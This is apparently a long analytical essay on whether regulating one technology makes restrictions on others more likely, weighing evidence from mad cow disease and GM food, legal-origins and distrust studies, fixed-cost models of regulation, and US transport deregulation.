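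Even if the evidence linking food scares to opposition to GM food is sound, the link begins with a failure to restrict. On Vogel's account, people turned against GM food because they discovered that officials should have restricted beef years earlier and hadn't. The same failure led to the 1996 export ban, so it is a common cause, and the case does not pass the test for cross-technology spillover. The case even suggests that restricting one technology early could make people more willing to accept another. If the British government and the Commission had acted firmly in 1989, Europeans might have had more faith in the scientists who told them that GM maize was safe.

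A restriction can also spread alarm by itself. In 1996, shortly after France restricted asbestos, President Jacques Chirac announced that all 40,000 students at the country's largest university would have to move because of the asbestos there. People asked why the government had left the students there for so long, and were not reassured. The slaughter of cattle across Britain may have had a similar effect by showing everyone how serious the danger was. If so, the distrust came partly from the restriction and partly from the delay, and Vogel's evidence can't separate the two. But an early restriction would have given people less reason for anger.

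The United States banned British cattle in 1989, had no comparable scandal, and later approved GM crops readily. European countries that imposed restrictions late and had a scandal rejected them. This is what we would expect if the scandal, rather than the restrictions, made Europeans wary of GM crops. But the comparison is weak evidence, because American regulators also worked closely with the biotechnology industry and wanted it to grow.

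Comparing countries within Europe removes some of these differences, and the result is less favourable to Vogel. Britain had the worst of the cattle disease, but it is not among the countries he lists as blocking the maize. Austria is on his list, but it had joined the EU only the year before the crisis and brought strict environmental policies with it. Which countries blocked GM crops may depend more on green politics than on exposure to mad cow disease. Vogel could reply that people in a single market eat food from other member countries, so a British scandal frightens Austrians too. That is plausible, but it would leave no unaffected European country for comparison.

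In 2001 the EU banned meat and bone meal from all animal feed, although there was no evidence that feeding it to animals other than cattle was dangerous. This ban clearly grew out of an earlier restriction, but it only tightened existing rules on cattle disease, so we can learn little from it about other technologies.

### Which fears became laws?

A general loss of trust should have affected more than GM food. In early 2001 the *Washington Post*, quoted by Vogel, described Europeans as afraid of GM maize, hormones in meat, mad cow disease, a measles vaccine, mobile phones, and blood clots from narrow airline seats. But European governments kept the vaccine and the phones on the market, so the bans were narrower than the fear.

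Vogel's comparison with supersonic aircraft may explain the difference. Many Americans in the 1970s saw no personal benefit in supersonic airliners, and many Europeans in the 1990s saw none in GM food. About two-thirds of Europeans said they would not buy GM fruit even if it tasted better. But people had an obvious use for mobile phones. Distrust probably made it easier to restrict technologies that few people wanted, and had much less effect on ones that people already relied on.

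After the prosecutions over contaminated blood, French ministers accepted nearly every recommendation from their new food safety agency, partly because they feared legal penalties if they refused. A medical scandal may therefore have made food rules stricter. But France declined to ban blood donors who had stayed in Britain, which suggests that even ministers who feared prosecution had to consider the drawbacks of a restriction.

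### Can a few famous cases outweigh a hundred?

In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published a symposium on Vogel's book and *The Reality of Precaution*, in which Wiener and his co-editors had found no large shift towards greater European precaution across 100 random risks. In his review, "Missing the Wood for the Trees", Adam Burgess accepted that *The Reality of Precaution* had the better evidence but was still inclined to agree with Vogel. In his view, precaution in Europe is often symbolic, a way for Europeans to express their identity, and a long list of scored risks can hide a change in the few that matter politically. Jane Winn also preferred Vogel's account, which better matched her experience of living in Europe, though she conceded that her view was impressionistic.

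Wiener and colleagues replied that Burgess and Winn were confusing what European politicians say with what their laws do. They compared researchers who pick their own cases to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. Even if a case study is accurate, it can't show how common its pattern is.

The two books disagree less about the facts than this exchange suggests. Both find that Europe became stricter about hormones in beef, GM food, climate change and chemicals. They differ on only one shared case, mad cow disease. Wiener and colleagues judge that the United States was stricter, mainly because of its rule on blood donors. Vogel left that rule out on the grounds that business did not cause the risk, but Wiener and colleagues point out that hospitals and blood banks are businesses.

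Their strongest evidence comes from food. If the scares had made Europe cautious about food in general, the food risks in their data should have moved together. Instead, they found that food and farming risks followed seven different patterns, only one of which was the flip-flop.

Wiener and colleagues also found a problem with the timing of one of Vogel's causes. Summarizing his book in The Regulatory Review, Vogel argued that American procedures had come to guard mainly against false positives (restrictions on things that turn out to be safe), while Europeans worried about false negatives (dangers that regulators let through). Wiener and colleagues answered that American presidents had required agencies to weigh costs and benefits at least a decade before 1990, and that the EU adopted a similar procedure from 2001. If such reviews restrain regulators, they should have held back the United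 States in the 1980s and Europe in the 2000s, but Vogel describes a different pattern.

Still, Burgess has a point, because the random sample contains so few prominent new technologies. A public could turn against three or four of them without much effect on an average that includes snowboarding. But any comparison of prominent risks depends on which ones are chosen. Europe looks cautious on GM food and climate change, while America looks cautious on tobacco, soot and terrorism. A fair test would have listed the technologies in advance, perhaps from newspaper coverage in 1990, and then followed all of them. Neither book did this. Vogel's cases can show how distrust from one scandal might spread to another technology. The random sample can show that this didn't make Europe cautious about most things, but how often it happens among prominent technologies remains unknown.

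### Was Europe cautious before the scares?

In *The History of Precaution* (2014), the legal historian Noga Morag-Levine argues that both books start too late. In the decades before the First World War, much of Europe restricted dangerous products earlier than the United States did. White phosphorus in matches rotted the jaws of the workers who made them. Finland banned such matches in 1872, Denmark in 1874 and Britain in 1908. Congress did not act until 1912, when it taxed them heavily. Sweden banned toys containing lead or mercury in 1906. Morag-Levine treats the strict American rules of the 1970s as a brief exception that Vogel mistook for the norm.

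She attributes the difference to two older ideas about who decides when a danger justifies a rule. In the English common law tradition, which Americans inherited, people who complained of a nuisance had to prove the harm in court, so judges made the final decision. On the European continent, governments claimed a broad power, known as "police", to protect public health as they saw fit. She finds the same division in recent cases. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a toxic chemical, because the agency that set it had not first shown a significant risk. In 2002 a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic that farmers gave animals to promote growth, although a scientific committee had found no immediate danger to people.

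Legal tradition would be another common cause, and a much older one than mad cow disease. But Morag-Levine calls her historical examples anecdotal. Britain also fits the explanation poorly, because it has the common law but has often regulated differently from the United States. She answers that Britain absorbed more continental ideas, which may be true, but an explanation that allows for any mixture of the two traditions is hard to refute. A centuries-old tradition also can't explain why the EU approved GM maize in 1997 and stopped approving new crops soon afterwards. At most, it explains why a scare met less resistance from the courts in Europe than it would have in America.

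Her other suggestion, a change in voting rules, fits the dates better. Before the Single European Act, any member government could block most European environmental laws. Afterwards, many of them needed only a large majority. Between 1989 and 1991, by a count she takes from Vogel's book, the EU passed more environmental laws than in the previous twenty years. The new rules could therefore have let many restrictions pass at once, even if nobody had become more fearful and no restriction had led to another.

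The precautionary principle comes closer to real spillover, because an idea that officials had used against air pollution later became a legal defence for restrictions on farming. West German governments developed it in the 1970s and used it in the 1980s to cut sulphur from smokestacks, before scientists fully understood why the forests were dying. The EU treaties and a 1995 French law applied it to the environment, but French officials later extended it to food. In 2000 the Commission said that it also covered human, animal and plant health, and two years later the European court relied on it in the antibiotic case.

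Morag-Levine distinguishes between using the precautionary principle to permit governments to regulate an uncertain risk and using it to require them to. European courts have mostly used it to permit regulation. They have usually rejected complaints that EU institutions were not cautious enough, though the French ruling on Novartis's maize looks like an exception. The principle therefore made new restrictions easier to defend once a government wanted them, but it rarely forced a government to act. Restrictions were also possible without it, since the 1985 hormone ban came eight years before the principle entered the treaties.

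## Why do business and labour rules cluster by country?

Health and safety rules give little evidence that some countries are strict about everything, but business and labour rules give more. In the early 2000s, a group of economists including Andrei Shleifer of Harvard began measuring these rules country by country. They found that governments that make it hard to start a business also tend to make it hard to dismiss workers. We would expect roughly this pattern if restrictions led to further restrictions, but distrust or an inherited legal system could also produce it.

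### How closely the rules go together

*The Regulation of Labor* (Botero, Djankov and colleagues, 2004) scored the labour laws of 85 countries as of 1997 from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more protection for workers. New Zealand scored 0.16 on employment law and Portugal 0.81. Portugal's constitution forbade employers to dismiss anyone without cause, and employers had to pay at least 50 percent extra for overtime. New Zealand allowed dismissal without cause and required no extra pay for overtime.

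The employment scores were correlated with two measures from earlier work. One was the number of official steps needed to open a business, which ranged from 2 in Australia and Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. The other was how rigidly the law prescribes what courts must do in two simple cases, evicting a tenant and collecting a bounced cheque. The correlation was 0.34 with the number of steps (on a logarithmic scale), and 0.33 and 0.41 with the two court measures, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

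A correlation of 0.34 leaves room for many exceptions. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two countries at random, the one with stricter rules on opening a business will also have the stricter employment law about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two kinds of rules were unrelated.

Some rules, such as those on social security, don't fit the cluster. Countries with generous social security tend to require fewer steps to open a business, because rich countries spend more on benefits and demand less paperwork. New Zealand and Portugal differ widely on employment law but scored 0.72 and 0.74 on social security.

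### Distrust as an explanation

In 2010 Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust*, proposed that people who distrust one another want more rules. They used the World Values Survey, which asked people in dozens of countries whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. A country's distrust is the share who gave the second answer. In a working paper of the same title, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2009) had compared distrust with a wider set of rules:

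| Type of rule | Share of the variation between countries that distrust accounts for |
|---|---|
| Steps to open a business | 32% |
| Limits on companies' freedom to set prices | 34% |
| Hiring, hours and dismissal | 11% |
| Formality of court procedure | 15% |
| State regulation of the minimum wage (21 rich countries) | 65% |

Nordic and English-speaking countries combine high trust with few steps to open a business, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tend to have low trust and many steps. Trust is much less closely related to employment law, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden have high trust but strict employment laws. Among poor countries, distrust and regulation are not reliably related.

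A chapter of *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) argues that a correlation across countries in one period can't show whether distrust causes rules or rules cause distrust. Aghion and colleagues had some evidence that distrust leads to rules. Within a country, people who distrust others are more likely to want the government to take responsibility and to think that competition does harm. The differences are small, about 0.16 and 0.10 points on ten-point scales. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, distrustful people were four percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be better than a market.

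Later surveys complicate the link between distrust and support for regulation. Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, argue that the effect of distrust depends on how much confidence people have in the state and in large companies. This is plausible because someone who distrusts strangers may distrust officials even more. *Radical Distrust*, which covers up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies, finds that trusting people hold more moderate views on government intervention. Distrust may therefore produce both fierce opponents and fierce supporters of regulation.

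### The model with two stable states

Aghion and colleagues also built a model in which distrust and rules reinforce each other. Families first raise their children to be honest or dishonest ("civic" or "uncivic" in the paper). Each child later learns how much their own business would produce, an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A dishonest owner also does damage *e*, which is greater than 1, to society, for example by polluting, while an honest owner does none. The honest share of the population is *α*.

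People then vote on whether to let anyone open a business or to require a permit. If they don't require a permit, everyone opens a business. The average gain per person is then ½ − (1 − *α*)*e*, because the average business produces ½, and a share 1 − *α* of businesses are dishonest and each do damage *e*.

The officials who issue permits come from the same population. Honest officials refuse every application because they can't tell which applicants are honest. Dishonest officials sell permits for ½, the price that earns them the most. Honest applicants won't pay a bribe, so a business opens only when a dishonest applicant who can produce more than ½ meets a dishonest official. The average gain is (1 − *α*)²/2 × (¾ − *e*). This is negative because each of these businesses does more damage than it produces, but far fewer of them open.

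Suppose *e* is 2. If 80 percent of people are honest, the average gain is 0.1 without permits and −0.025 with them, so people vote for free entry. If only 60 percent are honest, the average gains are −0.3 and −0.1, so people vote for permits. The vote changes when about 73 percent are honest. Below that share, people want regulation even though they know the officials are corrupt, because they expect unregulated businesses to be worse. The paper presents this as the main puzzle its model solves.

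The rules in turn affect how families raise their children. Without permits, honesty has a slight advantage because the model gives honest people a small bonus in production. With permits, dishonesty has the advantage. Honest people never get to open a business, while dishonest people sometimes do and can also collect bribes when they serve as officials, for a total expected payoff of 3/8 × (1 − *α*). A country above the threshold therefore moves towards complete honesty and no permits, while one below it moves towards complete dishonesty and strict permits. Both end states are stable because a small change in the number of honest people gives families a reason to raise their children in a way that reverses it.

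### What happened after communism

To test whether rules affect trust, Aghion and colleagues looked at the end of communism in eastern Europe, when governments gave up much of their near-total control of the economy within a few years. People there already trusted one another little. The model predicts that where trust is low, freeing business will at first increase corruption, reduce trust further and make people want the controls back. Hardly anyone could run a business under central planning, so officials had few permits to sell. Dishonesty became more profitable after the change because there were many more permits.

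In a 2006 survey, 81 percent of households in the former communist countries said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in these countries than in rich market economies, and support for competition fell further. The share of parents who named unselfishness as something children should learn at home fell in these countries while it rose elsewhere.

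The evidence on trust itself is weaker. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more than in the rich market economies, but distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, which could easily be chance. A clearer sign is that distrust of others among people aged 16 to 24 rose relative to the over-65s, by 6.2 points more than in the rich market economies. A change in upbringing would explain this better than nostalgia among the old.

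The end of communism is a poor test of the claim that restrictions lead to more restrictions. These governments removed rules where trust was already low, whereas the critics worry about adding rules in countries such as the United States, where trust is fairly high. The currency, the courts and the political system also changed at about the same time, so there is very little evidence here about the effect of any single rule.

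### Legal origins as an explanation

Shleifer and two other economists argued instead that countries inherited their style of regulation. England developed the common law, in which judges make much of the law by settling disputes. France developed a civil law based on codes, and Napoleon built a strong central bureaucracy to enforce them. Conquest and colonization then spread both systems around the world.

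*The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2008) compared countries of similar income. Those with French civil law required about twice as many steps to open a business as those with common law. They also scored just over a quarter of a point higher on labour regulation, where scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. Their governments owned more of the press and relied more on conscription.

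This looks like the legal tradition that Noga Morag-Levine uses to explain European precaution, and it would also be a common cause. A government in Senegal might regulate both shops and wages because it inherited French law, without either set of rules leading to the other. But La Porta and colleagues also describe something closer to spillover. In their view, civil law governments tend to extend control to new activities because they already have the means. Napoleon, for example, could conscript soldiers from every village because his officials were already there. This mechanism depends on the cost of each additional set of rules.

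Countries with French civil law do not have stricter rules than common law countries in every field. Common law countries require companies that sell shares to disclose more to investors, and give their financial regulators larger budgets and staffs. La Porta and colleagues reply that these rules support markets rather than replace them. That may be right, but an American company preparing to sell shares would still find them restrictive. The pattern also fails in Scandinavia, where labour rules are the strictest of any legal family but opening a business takes no more steps than in common law countries.

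Critics have asked whether legal origin merely stands in for something else, such as politics, since European socialists may have written the labour laws. La Porta and colleagues answered that the difference persists among autocracies, where no democratic majority could have voted for the rules. French-law autocracies require about 56 percent more steps than common-law ones.

Separating law from the rest of colonial rule is harder. Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011), in *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, point out that among countries that received their legal system from outside, the legal family almost perfectly matches the colonial power, which also brought its own policies. Chang, Chilton and colleagues (2024), in *Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws*, found that sharing a former colonizer makes the content of two countries' present-day laws more alike, by roughly twice as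 much as sharing a legal family. This weakens the argument that law is what matters, though a shared colonial past would still be a common cause.

*Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2021) offers the most relevant criticism for new technologies. It found that countries with the same legal origin tend to have similar property laws, but that legal origin does little to predict how similar their antitrust laws are. Antitrust law is newer than property law, and inherited legal styles may have even less influence on rules for gene editing or AI, which governments started writing much later.

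### Why don't health and safety rules cluster too?

Business and labour rules may cluster partly because of their subject matter. Permits to open a business and rules on dismissing workers both apply to nearly every company, and both reflect a view of how far the state should supervise private agreements, so a distrustful public or a legal tradition could easily affect both. Rules on beef hormones and diesel soot have less in common, because each depends on its own scientific findings, industry and past scandals.

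The choice of countries also matters. Botero and colleagues compared 85 countries at every level of income, whereas the study of a hundred random risks compared only the United States and Europe. A modest tendency across 85 countries can disappear in a comparison of two places. Of the 20 risks on which one side was always stricter, the split was 11 to 9, so the same side would be stricter on both of two randomly chosen risks about 48 percent of the time. The 61 percent figure for business and employment rules is an average over all pairs of countries, and it would be closer to 50 percent for two countries with similar levels of trust. The risk study also treated Europe as a single unit, although its countries belong to several legal families.

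Differences in measurement probably explain less. The economists' counts show how far apart two countries are, which the US-Europe scores do not. But the correlation between business and labour rules across countries is a relative measure, as those scores are, so neither can detect a general tightening. If every government doubled its paperwork, for example, the correlation would stay the same.

Subject matter and the choice of countries both seem to contribute, but these studies can't separate their effects. That would require scoring health and safety rules across the same 85 countries. If those rules clustered too, the even split between the United States and Europe would just reflect how similar the two are.

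### Could rules on one technology tip a country?

The two-state model is the best theoretical argument that a country could slide into regulating everything. But the vote in the model is about permits for business as a whole, so rules on one technology would have the same effect only if several further conditions held.

The country would have to start near the threshold, or the rules would have to last a very long time. Suppose that 95 percent of people are honest, that the threshold is 73 percent as in the example above, and that nine in ten children take after their parents. Even if the families of the remaining tenth all chose dishonesty, the honest share would fall to 86 percent after one generation, 77 percent after two and 69 percent after three, so only the third generation would vote for strict permits.

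The rules would also have to survive until then. Above the threshold, people in the model are better off without permits and would vote to abolish them at the next opportunity. A mistaken restriction can push the country across the threshold only if voters cannot repeal it, and nothing in the model stops them from doing so.

Finally, the rules would have to affect enough people to change how families raise their children. If the restricted technology accounts for 1 percent of business opportunities and 5 percent of people are dishonest, the expected reward for dishonesty is 0.01 × 3/8 × 0.05, or about 0.0002, while the average business produces 0.5. Even a slight reward for honesty in the rest of the economy would outweigh the reward for dishonesty. The model assumes the reward for honesty is close to zero to keep the mathematics simple, and a tiny rule can corrupt a country in the model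 only because of that simplification. The mechanism also depends on bribery, so a licence that honest officials administer gives nobody a reason to raise dishonest children.

None of these studies shows a single rule tipping a country from one state to the other, and Scandinavia is evidence against the idea. Sweden has had strict employment laws, yet it was the most trusting country in the 1990 survey and opening a business there remained easy.

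The closest thing to direct evidence that some economic rules influence others comes from deregulation. *Employment Outcomes and the Interaction Between Product and Labor Market Deregulation* (Fiori, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2008) followed rich countries from 1980 to 2002 and found signs that looser labour rules tended to follow when governments opened product markets to competition. Tracking the same countries over time gives better evidence than a snapshot, though a government elected to free the economy might have planned both reforms from the start. If the effect is real, protecting companies from competition would presumably encourage stricter labour rules, likely because protected companies earn extra profits, which gives unions more to fight for. AI developers and makers of DNA synthesizers have no such link.

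## Does one set of rules make the next easier to pass?

The same government might regulate both AI developers and makers of DNA synthesizers, even though the two industries don't share profits or a workforce. If it sets up an office to license AI models, it has already done part of the work of licensing DNA synthesizers. The historian Isser Woloch argued that conscription under Napoleon similarly extended an administration that already reached the villages. Economists have modeled this idea and tested some of the model's predictions.

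### The cost of setting up a regulator

Before anyone can apply a new rule, somebody has to draft it, win a vote, hire staff and work out how to catch offenders. This takes much the same money and effort whether the rule covers a thousand people or a million. In 2005, Mulligan and Shleifer worked out the consequences of these fixed costs in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*.

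In their model, each rule deals with one kind of dispute. Suppose *n* disputes of this kind arise each year, a rule is worth *b* per dispute, and applying it costs *c* per dispute. The government adopts the rule when *n* × (*b* − *c*) is greater than the fixed cost, *F*. A larger population has more disputes of every kind, so the government adopts more rules. It also adopts more if *F* falls.

Suppose a licence for DNA synthesizers would be worth $8 million a year, after subtracting the cost of handling applications. A new office to run it would cost $10 million a year however many laboratories applied, so the proposal fails. But if an AI agency already exists, and its lawyers, inspectors and computer systems can do some of the work, the extra fixed cost might be only $7 million a year. The licence would then be worth $1 million more than it costs, and the proposal would pass. This would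 be cross-technology spillover even if nobody had become more afraid of technology.

In this example, the AI agency changes the outcome only for rules worth between $7 million and $10 million a year, because more valuable rules would have passed anyway and less valuable ones still fail. It has this effect only if it has what Mulligan and Shleifer call transferable regulatory capabilities, meaning staff, powers, data and procedures that make another rule cheaper to run. If all its employees test software and none can inspect a laboratory, the DNA licence still costs close to $10 million.

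In this example, the DNA licence could be a hidden benefit of the AI law, though a critic of AI regulation might count it as a hidden cost. If the licence is worth $8 million to the whole country, the country gains $1 million a year. But the model can only explain why more rules pass, not show whether they are good, because *b* is what a rule is worth in politics, which may differ from its value to the public. If the licence is worth $8 million in politics only because established laboratories want to keep out competitors, and its value to the country is $5 million, the country loses $2 million a year.

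The same calculation applies to repeal. If the legislature later closed the AI agency, the DNA licence would have to cover the full $10 million and would no longer be worth keeping.

### Do bigger states have more rules?

Fixed costs are hard to observe, so Mulligan and Shleifer tested the prediction about population. They measured the size of the text of the laws of 37 American states, which came to tens of thousands of pages for a typical state. Population and the amount of law were closely correlated (0.88 on logarithmic scales), and a state with twice as many people had about 24 percent more law. Crowding doesn't seem to be the reason, because Texas and New York had similar populations and similar amounts of law, although New York is about six times as densely populated. Income per person made no clear difference either.

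Illinois has twice as many people as Indiana and about 40 percent more law. Much of the extra law covers the same subjects in more detail. Both states ban dog fighting, for example, but Illinois uses more than five times as much text, with separate provisions on breeding, advertising, equipment and premises. Illinois also has a law on installing peepholes in apartment doors, for which Mulligan and Shleifer knew of no equivalent in Indiana. The peephole law is more relevant to spillover than the dog-fighting provisions because only it extends regulation to a new subject.

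Larger states also adopted rules earlier. Across 37 occupations that states came to license, the ten largest states typically acted about five years before the ten smallest. In 1910 the large states averaged 4.6 million people and the small ones 0.3 million, so the small states didn't wait until they had grown to the same size. Mulligan and Shleifer think the small states saved money by copying other states' rules. Larger states also regulated the telegraph and women's working hours earlier, though the link with size was weaker for working hours.

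Here the same rule spreads from one place to another, as in Robin Hanson's account of regulators who copy each other. Mulligan and Shleifer used the licensing data to compare large states with small ones. They could have used it to test whether a state that had just licensed one occupation was quicker to license the next, which would be closer to spillover.

Bailey, Broughel and McLaughlin (2020) repeated the test with newer data in *Larger Polities Are More Regulated*. They used software to count the individual restrictions in the administrative codes of 46 states, and found that states with twice the population had about 25 percent more restrictions. With all of Mulligan and Shleifer's controls, the figure fell to about 16 percent and was only marginally significant. National governments fit this pattern less well. Australia has fewer people than Canada, but its federal government has nearly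 twice as many restrictions.

Bailey and colleagues list other reasons why larger populations might have more rules. People may do each other more harm when there are more of them, or those who lose from a rule may find it harder to organize. Either could produce the same correlation even if regulators cost nothing to set up. The state results are consistent with fixed costs, but they don't show that fixed costs are responsible.

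In the American states, a population 43 percent larger goes with about 12 percent more law. If fixed costs are the reason, cutting every fixed cost from $10 million to $7 million should also add roughly 12 percent, because in the model that cut has the same effect as the larger population. An AI agency's transferable capability would lower the cost of only a few rules, so its effect on the total amount of law should be far smaller.

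### The draft as a test of transferable capability

The best test of whether governments can reuse capability built for one policy to carry out another comes from military conscription. Every army has some volunteers, so a government chooses whether to add a draft. A draft requires a register of young men, offices around the country, doctors to examine recruits and people to pursue those who don't turn up. A government that already has officials everywhere can run one more cheaply.

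In *Conscription as Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) compared about 130 countries between 1985 and 1996. They took civil law as a sign that a country had inherited an extensive bureaucracy. Among countries with armies of similar relative size, those with common law were about 50 percentage points less likely to have a draft. The likelihood of a draft was also roughly 5 to 7 percentage points higher for each doubling of population.

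If common law countries simply had a stronger preference for markets, Mulligan and Shleifer argue, those with a draft should have been more willing to let people pay to avoid it. None of the nine common law countries with a draft in 1996 allowed this, whereas 13 of the 86 others did. A draft with exemptions and payments takes more administration, so a lack of administrators would explain the difference better than a preference for markets. But the sample is small, and even if common law countries were as likely as the others to allow payment, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the nine did.

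The death penalty doesn't fit the theory. It also has high fixed costs because of the system of appeals, yet common law countries were more likely to have it. Mulligan and Shleifer call this result puzzling.

A larger problem is that the study never measured how many officials a country had or what they could do. It inferred this from the country's legal family, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the rest of its colonial history. Conscription also proved reversible. Most western European countries, including France, ended it within a few years of 1996, although they still had the offices and registers. A capable bureaucracy may make a new restriction affordable, but governments can still drop the restriction when they no longer want it.

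Mulligan and Shleifer suggest, but don't test, that forming an interest group also has a fixed cost, and that an existing group can take up new causes with little extra effort. For example, workers form a union to raise wages, and the union later lobbies for tariffs. Similarly, organizations that win AI rules might then campaign for rules on synthetic biology. But a trade association that AI companies set up to fight AI rules could also go on to fight the next ones. And many people who worry about AI already worry about engineered viruses, so they might have campaigned on both even if no AI law had passed.

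### Why early choices last

Political scientists have a broader explanation for why rules accumulate, called path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds, and if that is red too, it rises to three-quarters. The proportions eventually settle at levels that depend heavily on the first few draws.

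Pierson takes from economics four reasons why institutions behave like this. They are expensive to set up, people get better at using them, they become more useful as others adapt to them, and people back whatever they expect to win. He thinks the effect is stronger in politics than in business. Badly run companies lose customers to competitors, which agencies rarely have. Politicians would face the drawbacks of a change of course now, while the benefits might arrive after they had left office. People who create an agency also often make it hard to abolish, because they expect their opponents to win power one day.

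This explains why a licensing system for AI might outlast the reasons for it, but most of Pierson's argument concerns a single institution, not how one institution affects another. He does borrow from the economist Douglass North the idea that institutions come in sets whose members support each other. For example, an AI licence might lead to a market in liability insurance for AI developers, and insurers might then press for rules on whatever else they cover. In *Meta Governance of Path Dependencies*, Braithwaite makes a similar argument on a larger scale, that markets, welfare states and regulation have grown together and that crises drive the process. Neither argument shows that restricting one technology leads to restrictions on another.

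Path dependence can also prevent a capability from transferring. According to Eisner's *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History*, an agency's past development limits which policies are feasible later. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which has built up its privacy policy case by case, much as judges build up the common law. The commission has ordered some companies to delete algorithms developed from improperly obtained data. According to the essay, even this new remedy can keep the commission tied to its old idea of what counts as harm. An experienced agency may therefore find it easier to extend its usual approach than to adopt the one a new technology needs.

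### Growth after crises

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the best-known account of how government grows, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government took on new powers in wars and depressions. It gave up many of them afterwards, but kept more than it would have had without the crisis, because new agencies had gained supporters and people had become used to a larger government.

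Higgs's history includes powers that moved from one field to another. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency during the war. Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close every bank in the United States. In 1918 Congress also set up a corporation to lend money to war industries, and in 1932 it used that corporation as a model for one that lent to struggling banks and railways.

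Roosevelt's closing of the banks shows how an old law can have an unexpected use, although it was not a typical technology restriction. He cited the 1917 act, so the connection is clear. It is less clear how much difference the act made. Many states had already closed or restricted their banks, and Congress approved Roosevelt's decision within days. Without the act, he might have had to wait until the end of the week. An old power probably matters more when the legislature is too divided or slow to grant a new one.

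### Why regulation might lead to more regulation

In *The Regulatory Ratchet*, Lee (2019) claims that regulation almost always leads to more regulation. He argues that regulators gain little when a rule works and lose little when it fails. Many people each lose a little from the rule, often without knowing why, while those who profit from it organize to defend it. When the rule causes a new problem, people demand a solution, and adding a rule is easier than repealing the old one.

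In most of Lee's examples, rules lead to more rules in the same field rather than spilling over into others. For example, rules restricting hostile takeovers weakened a check on executives' pay. When pay rose, Congress removed the tax deduction for salaries above $1 million. Companies then switched to stock options, and Congress and federal agencies regulated those too.

Lee's longest example links a wartime limit on wages to a change in health care two decades later. During the Second World War, the American government limited wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance instead. Congress made this insurance tax-free, which gave people a strong reason to get it through their jobs. With income tax at 20 percent, an employee would save $600 a year on a $3,000 policy. But people lost the insurance when they stopped working, and Lee argues that this helped the campaign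 for Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly.

A restriction on AI could have similar side effects. If it made AI tutoring or medical advice scarce, for example, people might demand price controls on what remained. But this mechanism depends on the first rule harming a neighbouring market, so it gives no reason to expect an AI law to affect gene editing or supersonic aircraft unless the law first causes a problem there.

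Lee acknowledges that his model can't explain why the ratchet sometimes fails. For example, Congress repealed the penalty for not having health insurance, and Lee suggests it was able to because people saw their premiums rise every year. He also says that nobody has yet tracked the ratchet across a wide variety of fields. He chose his examples because they show regulation leading to more regulation, so they show that this can happen, but not that it almost always does.

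The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* objects to a similar argument by Hanson. It points out that rules often weaken over time, as in finance, because the companies they cover work to weaken them and some administrations enforce them less. This matters for AI because Lee's argument depends on the losers being scattered and badly informed. That may describe patients who never receive a treatment that AI would have discovered, but not AI companies, which know exactly what a licence costs them.

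### What gets in the way

Even a capable agency needs a legislature with time to give it new work. A parliament that spends two years on an AI law may have no time for a DNA law, so the first restriction would delay the second. Even when new laws pass, too many of them can overload a government and weaken its ability to handle future problems, according to the European Research Council article *When policies pile up*.

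Budgets have a similar effect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) describe policy triage, in which agencies with too many tasks concentrate on some policy areas and neglect others. The fixed-cost model leaves this out, so it applies only if the AI agency's inspectors have time to visit laboratories without neglecting data centres. If they are already overworked, the agency has to hire more, and most of the saving disappears.

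Some of the work of passing a rule has to be repeated for the next one. American agencies must let the public comment on each new rule and check whether its benefits exceed its costs. Nielson (2017) notes in *Sticky Regulations* that these procedures delay rules and sometimes stop them altogether. An old agency has more practice with the procedures than a new one, but it still has to follow them.

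The companies that would lose from the second restriction can also organize against it, and may do so earlier than they otherwise would have because they have seen what happened to AI companies. Their opposition makes the second restriction politically harder to pass, even as the AI agency makes it easier to administer.

### Trains, trucks and planes

American transport may be the best example of restrictions spreading between technologies through an existing agency. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. Trucks then began to take business from the railways, which complained that truckers could charge whatever they liked. In 1935 Congress also gave the commission power over trucking companies, and truckers usually needed its permission to carry goods between states. Joseph Eastman, a member of the commission, had been a leading advocate of the change.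 Three years later, Congress put airlines under similar controls, though it set up a new agency for them. The loosening of restrictions later spread between these industries too.

The rules on railways came before those on trucks, as expected, and both the commission and its staff connect the two. The railways also had a motive that the fixed-cost model leaves out, because companies under restrictions want their rivals to face them too. But the Great Depression may be a common cause, since it made many people think that competition had become destructive. Britain introduced licences for trucks in 1933, so the United States might have restricted trucking even without the commission. The commission probably hastened the restrictions and influenced their form.

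Four decades later, the process reversed. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on why flights were so much cheaper within California and Texas, where the federal agency didn't control fares. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes. By then Kennedy had turned to trucking, and in 1980 Congress removed most of the controls on trucks and railways, despite strong opposition from trucking companies and the truckers' union. Congress closed the airline agency at the end of 1984 and the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995.

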